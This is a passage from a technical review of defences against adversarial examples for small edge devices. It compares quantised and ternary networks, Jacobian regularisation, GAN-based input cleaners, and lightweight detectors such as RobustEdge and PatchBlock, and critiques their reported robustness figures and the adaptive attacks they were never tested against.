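Song, Fallon and Li (2020) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to quantisation loss, and concluded that adversarial training can't be applied directly to quantised models. However, Costa and Pinto's PGD-trained networks lost at most 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy when rounded to 8 bits, so the problem may be more serious at lower precision.

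One answer is to compress the network first and then fine-tune it on adversarial examples. If $f_8$ is the network with simulated 8-bit rounding, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_8(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attack and the weight update then both account for the rounding. A straight-through estimator can supply approximate gradients on the training computer, even if the device's software can't compute them. For a pruned network, the defender would also keep the deleted weights at zero. Since the network is already trained on the task, a few passes through the data might be enough, though it may still need more capacity than it has after compression.

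Song, Fallon and Li use a related approach, retraining the network to reduce adversarial and quantisation losses together. They report average accuracy under attack 7.55% higher on MNIST and 27.84% higher on CIFAR-10 than the next best method they studied. The attacks were gradient-based, and rounding can distort the gradients they use. Label-only attacks, or examples transferred from a full-precision copy, would help show whether the CIFAR-10 gain is real.

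### Jacobian regularisation

Adversarial training isn't the only way to make a network less sensitive to its input. Jacobian regularisation penalises the sensitivity directly. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of derivatives showing how much each of the network's $K$ outputs changes when each of its $D$ inputs changes slightly. Training minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2,$$

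where $z_k$ is the output for class $k$. The weight λ balances sensitivity against accuracy.

If $\|J\|_F$ is no more than 2 everywhere between the original and altered images, a perturbation of L2 size 0.5 can move the outputs by at most 1.0 in L2 distance. The gap between two class scores can then shrink by no more than about 1.4, so a correct class that leads by 1.5 stays ahead. But training penalises the Jacobian only at the training images, and it may be much larger nearby, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the correct class stays ahead.

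### Ternary networks

In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) claim that a form of low-precision training includes this defence automatically. They used QKeras, a tool for training quantised networks, to build a stochastic ternary network, in which each weight takes one of three values. Early in training, only some weights are rounded, and those with the smallest rounding error are more likely to be chosen. The rounded share then grows, potentially until the whole network is quantised.

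In their proof, they point out that QKeras computes each layer's Jacobian during backpropagation. But backpropagation uses these derivatives in any network, including the full-precision one they call undefended. Regularisation also has to penalise large derivatives, and the proof doesn't show that QKeras does so. They also argue that learning to cope with rounding noise makes a network robust to perturbations. That is plausible for random noise, but an attacker lines the perturbation up with the weights.

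*Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025) extends the work. Their full-precision network has 998,824 parameters and takes up 4,496 kilobytes. The ternary version takes up 410 kilobytes, which would fit in the one megabyte of flash memory on their chosen STM32 board. It classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 75.6% accuracy, or 80.6% with defensive distillation at $T=50$, compared with 75.2% for the full-precision network.

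The 8-bit version scored 33.8%, compared with 62.9% for the 2-bit version. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network reached 87.5% on the colour images, so the poor result probably comes from the training rather than 8-bit precision. The low 8-bit score makes the ternary network look better by comparison.

The 2023 robustness figures look remarkable. ResNetv1 and DS-CNN are undefended benchmark networks for small devices. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and the speech test uses spoken commands.

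| Test | CIFAR-10, ResNetv1 | CIFAR-10, ternary | SVHN, ResNetv1 | SVHN, ternary | Speech, DS-CNN | Speech, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 85.0% | 80.6% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| FGSM | 65.6% | 80.8% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 15.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD | 64.1% | 80.8% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 15.4% | 94.2% |
| Square attack | 65.5% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 91.7% | 15.1% | 94.3% |
| Boundary attack | 82.9% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 14.7% | 95.4% |

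A model that does better under attack than on clean images has usually faced a broken or very weak attack. Here FGSM and PGD had an L1 bound of 0.6, so the changes to all the pixels in an image could total at most 0.6. For a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this averages 0.15 brightness levels per pixel. An L∞ bound of 8/255 would allow a total change of about 32.

The Square attack had the opposite problem, as it evidently failed to find perturbations that must exist. Its L∞ bound was also 0.6, which is large enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. An effective attack at that bound should reduce a ten-class model to about 10% accuracy, but the ternary network was still 73.6% accurate on CIFAR-10.

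The speech results are suspicious too, because four very different attacks reduced DS-CNN to almost the same accuracy. A mismatch in how the altered recordings were prepared could produce this pattern.

The 2025 tests used larger bounds for FGSM and PGD, and the ternary network lost its advantage on CIFAR-10. Zakariyya and colleagues report that ResNetv1 generally did better on that dataset, on both clean and altered images. The ternary network did better on speech and beat ResNetv1 on house numbers under FGSM, PGD and the Square attack.

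Some of these attacks were still weak. The main Square test ran for only 10 iterations. PGD took 7 steps of 2/255 in a comparison that allowed changes of up to 32/255, so the steps could move a pixel at most 14 levels from its starting point. The most accurate CIFAR-10 version also relies on distillation, which Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated in Costa and Pinto's tests. Neither paper reports an attack designed around the network's rounding, such as one that transfers examples from a full-precision copy.

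Zakariyya and colleagues also made a ternary version of MobileNetV2 that reached 85.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and reportedly takes only 102 kilobytes, down from 8,796. That is 86 times smaller, but even cutting each weight from 32 bits to one would make the model only 32 times smaller. Either the method also removed many weights or the memory figure is wrong. They haven't tested this version's resistance to attack.

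PGD adversarial training therefore remains the better-supported choice for a small device. Costa and Pinto still called it the state of the art in 2024, and the 2025 paper doesn't compare its ternary network with a PGD-trained copy. However, Zakariyya and colleagues point out that adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks left out of the training. For example, PGD training at 8/255 doesn't expose a camera model to printed patches, which can change the pixels they cover by any amount.

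## Can a device clean or screen its inputs?

A device can also defend against adversarial examples by cleaning every input or rejecting suspicious ones before they reach the model. This doesn't require changing the model, and a filter can target printed patches, but the filter has to run on every input. Some filters are fast enough for a Raspberry Pi, at least on small images. It is much less certain that they would stop a determined attacker, because most of the tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the filter.

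### Defense-GAN redraws the image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images only. Its generator $G$ learns to draw handwritten digits, for example, but not digits covered in adversarial noise. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for the drawing closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The search works like this:

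1. Choose a random list of numbers $z$ and draw $G(z)$.
2. Measure the squared difference between the drawing and the input, and use backpropagation to find how it depends on $z$.
3. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that reduces the difference. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 200 steps.
4. Do all this from ten random starting points and keep the closest drawing.

The restarts matter because a search that begins with an image resembling a 1 may never reach a 7. More steps give a closer match, but too many lower accuracy under attack because the generator starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

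On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues used surrogate models to make FGSM examples with a bound of 0.3. Across eight pairings of classifier and surrogate, accuracy was between 21.3% and 80.5% without a defence and between 88% and 94% with Defense-GAN. Against the same attack on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with Defense-GAN was only 37% to 59%. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this to the large bound, which makes many of the clothes hard even for a person to recognise.

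A device can also flag an input as possibly adversarial if it differs too much from the closest image the generator can produce, since the generator should match a clean image better than an altered one. This works less well for small perturbations. Changing all 784 pixel values of a digit by 0.3 gives a total squared difference of 70.6, but changing them by 0.1 gives only 7.8, which is easier to mistake for the generator's own error in reproducing a clean image.

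### APE-GAN cleans in one pass

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained a generator that takes an adversarial image and outputs a cleaned version directly, without a search. This is roughly the reverse of AdvGAN, which trains a generator to make clean images adversarial.

Training needs pairs of images. Shen and colleagues altered each clean image $x$ with FGSM to get $x_a$, and trained the generator on a weighted sum of two losses:

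$$0.7\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i - G(x_a)_i\big)^2 \;+\; 0.3\cdot\big(1-\log D(G(x_a))\big).$$

The squared error pulls the output towards the original image. The other loss rewards outputs that the discriminator $D$ takes for clean images.

The discriminator has more influence than one would expect from these weights. If the perturbation changes every value by 0.1, removing it entirely lowers the weighted squared error by only 0.007, while raising the discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.055. Shen and colleagues don't report a version trained without the discriminator, so it's unclear whether its influence helps.

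The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The attacks all had white-box access to the classifier.

| Images | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no cleaner | 96.3% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, APE-GAN | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, no cleaner | 77.8% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | 26.4% | 19.2% | 30.5% | 32.2% |
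| ImageNet, no cleaner | 72.9% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, APE-GAN | 40.1% | 45.9% | 26.1% | 27.0% |

Cleaning unaltered images raised the error rate slightly, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet.

The cleaner trained only on FGSM examples but also worked against the other attacks, perhaps partly because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks make changes so small that rounding can disrupt them. Shen and colleagues had to store the adversarial examples as 32-bit numbers to avoid this, so a camera with 8-bit pixels would have stopped some of the attacks without a cleaner.

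Larger perturbations are harder to remove. With a CIFAR-10 cleaner trained at a bound of 0.1, the error rate under FGSM rose from 26.4% at that bound to 55.9% at 0.3. Adding the cleaner to an adversarially trained classifier could also increase errors. At 0.1, the classifier misclassified 12.2% of FGSM images by itself and 23.7% with APE-GAN in front of it. Against a two-step version of FGSM, though, the cleaner cut the error rate from 72.6% to 26.5%.

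### What 30 frames a second requires

Defense-GAN runs a search from each of ten starting points, with 200 steps per search, for a total of 2,000 steps per image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator. Processing video at 30 frames a second would therefore require 60,000 steps a second, or one every 17 microseconds. A chip running all ten searches in parallel would have 167 microseconds for each set of ten steps.

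Small boards are far too slow for this. The slowest microcontroller board in Huckelberry and colleagues' tests classifies about four CIFAR-10 images a second. If one search step took as long as one classification, cleaning a single image would take more than eight minutes. Cutting the search to 25 steps per starting point would still require 7,500 steps a second. In one test, that cut also lowered accuracy under attack from 98.8% to 94.7%.

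APE-GAN's computation is easier to estimate because the paper lists its layers. If they all use 3 × 3 filters, the CIFAR-10 cleaner has about 151,000 weights and needs about 10.3 million multiplications per image, or 310 million per second at 30 frames per second. A microcontroller could store the weights, which would take up 151 kilobytes at 8 bits each, but the cleaner might need as much computation as the small classifier it protects. The MNIST cleaner needs about 7.5 million multiplications per digit. A Defense-GAN generator of the same size would need about 30 billion, or 4,000 times as many.

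The computation needed to clean an image depends as much on the image's size as on the method. APE-GAN's ImageNet cleaner has more layers and takes 256 × 256 photographs, so it needs about 2.5 billion multiplications per photograph. Live video at 30 frames a second would need about 75 billion multiplications a second, far too many for a microcontroller.

A device that classifies one image at a time, such as a lock with a camera, could tolerate a longer delay. Defense-GAN might be practical for such a task on a phone with a graphics processor. These are only estimates, and neither paper reports a test on an edge device.

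### APE-GAN in a network meant for IoT devices

In *A Robust Neural Network against Adversarial Attacks*, Barr (2025) combined APE-GAN with a small convolutional network intended for IoT devices. Barr tested the combination on MNIST against DeepFool and L-BFGS, an older attack that uses a standard optimiser to find a small perturbation.

| Test | Standard network | With APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 100% | 99.6% |
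| DeepFool | 25.6% | 60.3% |
| L-BFGS | 30.8% | 69.4% |

The accuracy under attack is an average over several perturbation sizes. The gains are large, but Shen and colleagues' MNIST cleaner had an error rate of only 2.2% against each of these attacks. Different perturbation sizes could explain the gap, or the cleaner may have worked less well here.

Barr calls APE-GAN a form of adversarial training and describes retraining the classifier with it, so it's unclear whether the cleaner would have to run on the device or would only be used in training. This greatly affects how much memory and computation the device would need. Barr says the method is efficient enough for devices with limited resources, but doesn't report memory use, delay or any test on hardware. The paper gives two figures for accuracy on unaltered digits, 99.6% and 99.98%.

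### Defense-GAN for speech

Speech defences must also turn the cleaned result back into sound. In *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) convert the recording to a spectrogram and search for the generator input that produces the closest match. They measure closeness by comparing the eigenvalues of the two spectrograms. Earlier work had found that these eigenvalues differ more for adversarial sounds than for noisy ones. The generator then produces a new spectrogram from the chosen input, and a standard algorithm estimates the missing timing information and rebuilds the waveform for the speech recogniser.

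Five discriminators with filters of different sizes train the generator and are meant to keep training stable and preserve the variety of the generated speech. They are not used during cleaning, so they add no computation on the device.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested six attacks on three speech recognisers. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. These are the results for the best version of the defence:

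| Recogniser | Attack | Word error rate | Sentences fully correct | Average search iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | 4.2% | 79.2% | 159 |
| DeepSpeech | Metamorph | 6.8% | 80.3% | 27 |
| DeepSpeech | Genetic algorithm | 5.0% | 72.9% | 97 |
| DeepSpeech | Multi-objective search | 4.2% | 79.4% | 49 |
| Kaldi | Imperio | 3.3% | 82.4% | 47 |
| Lingvo | Robust Attack | 5.9% | 83.5% | 136 |

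Metamorph, Imperio and Robust Attack account for how a room changes sound. Against all six attacks, the defence did better than audio compression and an earlier speech version of Defense-GAN. Compression got 44% to 56% of sentences right, and the Defense-GAN version got 61% to 72% right.

The paper doesn't give the recognisers' accuracy without a defence, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It was probably large, since a successful targeted attack replaces the whole sentence. The paper also gives no results for cleaned versions of unaltered speech.

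The search takes far fewer iterations than Defense-GAN's 2,000 steps, and a speech device might need to run it only once per command. However, each iteration includes an eigenvalue comparison, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues give no running times. They warn that the search might never converge on long, noisy recordings. When several people are talking, the rebuilt sound might contain the adversarial perturbation again.

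### RobustEdge screens images before sending them

A detector doesn't have to reproduce the image, so it can be much smaller than a cleaner. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for a device that collects images and sends them over Wi-Fi to a classifier in the cloud. The detector runs on the device and blocks images that look adversarial. In principle, it could also guard a model on the device, but the paper doesn't test this.

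The detector has three convolutional layers and takes up about 12 kilobytes. Its decision depends on a quantity that Moitra and colleagues call energy, which has nothing to do with electricity. It is the average size of a layer's outputs:

$$E_i = \text{mean}\,|Z_i|.$$

Training pushes this average towards 0.1 at every layer for natural images, and towards 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0 at the three layers respectively for adversarial images. The adversarial images come from PGD attacks on an ordinary classifier.

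After training, Moitra and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,000 natural images. If an image's energy at the first layer is below the 62nd percentile for natural images, the detector accepts it and stops. If it is above the 97th percentile, the detector blocks it. Anything in between goes to the next layer. The last layer has a single threshold, at the 92nd percentile.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a decision takes 0.3 milliseconds at the first layer, 0.6 at the second and 1.3 at the third, a small part of the 33 milliseconds between video frames. These times appear to be for CIFAR-100's 32 × 32 images. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels, so all three layers might take about 64 milliseconds.

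The table gives results for the 16-bit detector. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, so random guessing gives 0.5. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The "missed errors" are adversarial images that the detector missed and the classifier mislabeled.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, AUC | CIFAR-100, missed errors | TinyImageNet, AUC | TinyImageNet, missed errors |
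|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.978 | 0% | 0.977 | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.80 | 6% | 0.70 | 10% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | 0.80 | 13% | 0.71 | 18% |
| Random noise | 0.973 | 0% | 0.975 | 0% |

The detector is much better at recognising PGD, the attack it trained on, than Carlini and Wagner's attack or AutoAttack. The low rates of missed errors for those two are also hard to reconcile with another score in the paper, F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. On CIFAR-100, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the unprotected classifier 89% of the time, so a missed-error rate of 6% means the detector caught at least 83% of the adversarial images. But its F1 score was only 0.72, which corresponds to catching roughly 59% with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images and about 5% false alarms.

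The detector flags random noise almost as reliably as it flags PGD attacks. This could cause false alarms on a real camera, because pictures taken in poor light are often noisy.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than the headline scores suggest. The detector lowered accuracy on natural CIFAR-100 images from 62% to 59%, so it blocked about 5% of the images the classifier would have got right. At 30 frames a second, it would block one or two good frames every second. Moitra and colleagues don't report precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches all of them, a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 50 false alarms for each real one, so precision is about 2%.

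The electricity savings also depend on the share of images that are adversarial. Blocking an image saves the energy needed to send it, and the paper's tests assume that half of all images are adversarial. Based on the Raspberry Pi measurements, even a detector that always stopped at the first layer would have to block more than about 6% of images to save more energy than it used.

The detector worked well with 16-bit and 12-bit numbers but detected attacks poorly at 8 bits and below. This is a problem for edge hardware because many small accelerators run only 8-bit networks.

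### PatchBlock looks for patches

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, built a filter for adversarial patches. It doesn't use a GAN or any other neural network, and has three stages:

1. **Chunking.** A window about 50 pixels wide slides across the image and cuts it into pieces.
2. **Separating.** The filter measures the mutual information between each piece and its neighbours, which is how much the pixel values in one tell you about those in the other. Patches tend to have unusually high values. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data repeatedly, then picks out the most unusual pieces, because these take the fewest splits to separate from the rest.
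3. **Mitigating.** The filter simplifies each suspicious piece using singular value decomposition, which breaks it into patterns ordered by importance. Keeping 85% to 90% of the information removes some of the patch's detail without blanking out that part of the picture.

On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the filter restored most of the accuracy that three ImageNet classifiers had lost to the Google Adversarial Patch, a well-known printable attack.

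| Model | Clean images | With the patch | Patch and PatchBlock | Filter time on the CPU | Model time on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.3% | 0.6% | 64.8% | 0.205 s | 0.053 s |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 0.204 s | 0.061 s |
| Vision transformer | 84.4% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 0.198 s | 0.095 s |

Accuracy was similar on the smaller Orin Nano, but the filter took about 0.32 seconds per image. That was still faster than two other patch defences, ODDR at 0.43 seconds and Jedi at 1.13.

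PatchBlock runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so the device can filter the next image while it classifies the current one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say this preserves the system's throughput. But on the Orin, the filter takes two to four times as long as the model, so the GPU would be idle much of the time. If the CPU handled one image at a time, the Orin would process about five a second. The researchers suggest filtering two to four images together, which could help if the CPU's cores work on them in parallel, but they don't report the resulting frame rate. Each image would still reach the model at least 0.2 seconds late, or six frames behind a camera running at 30 frames per second.

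PatchBlock is slower on larger images. For person detection at 416 × 416 pixels, it took 0.78 seconds on the Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano. It raised YOLOv4's score from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset when people carried the patch designed by Thys and colleagues. Those percentages match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the filter barely affects accuracy on clean images, but they report no results for clean images with the filter on. They also don't test GAN-made patches. A patch that looks like a dog or a moth might have more ordinary image statistics than the garish patches in these tests, and might be harder to find.

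### Attacking the filter and the model together

An attacker who knows about a cleaner can treat it as part of the target model. If $C$ is the cleaner, AdvGAN's misclassification loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f\big(C(x+G(x)),\,t\big)\big].$$

APE-GAN is an ordinary neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate through it when training the generator $G$. $G$ then learns perturbations that still work after cleaning. The attacker may need a larger perturbation but can use the same method.

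There is good evidence that an attacker can defeat the cleaner MagNet by using its gradients along with the classifier's. MagNet passes an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and rebuilds it. Samangouei and colleagues compared it with Defense-GAN on MNIST. Classifiers with MagNet were 46% to 76% accurate on FGSM examples made on a surrogate model. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% when the attacker used Carlini and Wagner's method with gradients from both the classifier and MagNet.

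Defense-GAN seemed to withstand white-box attacks, with 92% to 99% accuracy on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues even gave the attacker the random starting points for the defence's search. They argue that Defense-GAN resists these attacks because the attacker has to carry gradients back through all 200 search steps.

Their own results suggest that the white-box attacks failed for another reason, gradient masking. One of their classifiers kept 98.8% accuracy on MNIST under white-box FGSM, but only 91% to 93% under FGSM examples made on a surrogate. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 87.9% and 48% to 59%. The other three classifiers show the same pattern, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and use a surrogate, so a white-box attack that does worse than a surrogate attack hasn't found the defence's weak points. Their version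 of Carlini and Wagner's attack also ran for only 100 iterations, and it left two classifiers with 13% to 14% accuracy even when they were undefended.

An attacker can avoid the long chain of gradients. Because the cleaned image resembles the input, the attack can run the real search in the forward direction and pretend during backpropagation that the cleaner changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell_f\big(C(x),t\big) \approx \nabla_{x'}\,\ell_f(x',t)\Big|_{x'=C(x)}.$$

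This is the same idea as the straight-through estimator for rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against Defense-GAN in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), with partial success on MNIST. Esmaeilpour and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that filters can hide gradients without being reliable. They consider their own method safer because it builds a new spectrogram instead of filtering the old one. But its search also hides gradients, and they don't report an attack through it.

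Another approach uses the defender's generator, here called $G_d$, against the defence. The attacker looks for a drawing that resembles the original image but fools the classifier:

$$\min_z\ \|G_d(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_f\big(G_d(z),\,t\big).$$

If the attacker submits that drawing, Defense-GAN's search should find nearly the same one and pass it on. Bauer and Bindschaedler similarly note that examples from generative models may defeat Defense-GAN because they don't rely on a separate perturbation that it could remove. The attack can only use drawings the generator can produce, so it may fail for some images and target classes.

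Detectors have a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them. Against RobustEdge, an attacker could train a generator with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x',t) + \gamma\max\big(0,\;E_1(x')-\theta_1\big)\big], \qquad x' = x+G(x),$$

where θ₁ is the lower threshold at the first layer and γ is a weight. The early exit makes the attacker's job easier. An image that looks natural at the first layer skips the other two, so the attacker only has to fool eight small filters.

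Moitra and colleagues don't try this. Their "white-box" attacks use the classifier that supplied the detector's training examples, and ignore the detector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their attacker knows the defence, and acknowledge that an adaptive attack may reduce PatchBlock's protection, but they test only standard patches. PatchBlock's decision trees don't provide gradients, but an attacker could still penalise patches with unusual mutual information, or try many patches on a purchased device and keep those that work.

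Dynamic distillation is another option, because a surrogate trained on a protected device would learn to imitate the filter and the classifier together.

### The defences compared

No one has reported an adaptive attack against any of the defences designed for edge devices. If a paper gives no measurement, the table uses the estimates above.

| Defence | What it reduced in tests | Memory | Delay or work per input | Loss of clean accuracy | Adaptive attack tried? |
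|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack on small greyscale images | Not reported | 2,000 search steps | About 1 point at most on MNIST | Yes, with partial success |
| APE-GAN | FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks | About 151 KB at 8 bits for CIFAR-10 | One pass, about 10 million multiplications for CIFAR-10 | 0.4 to 1.1 points | Not in its paper; a similar cleaner failed |
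| Barr's APE-GAN network | DeepFool and L-BFGS on MNIST | Not reported | Not reported | 0.4 points | No |
| Defense-GAN for speech | Six attacks on speech recognisers | Not reported | 27 to 159 search iterations on average | Not reported | No |
| RobustEdge | PGD and similar attacks; weaker against AutoAttack | 12 KB | 0.3 to 1.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4 | 3 points | No |
| PatchBlock | Printable patches | Not reported | 0.20 s on a Jetson Orin, 0.32 s on an Orin Nano | Described as minimal, no figures | No |
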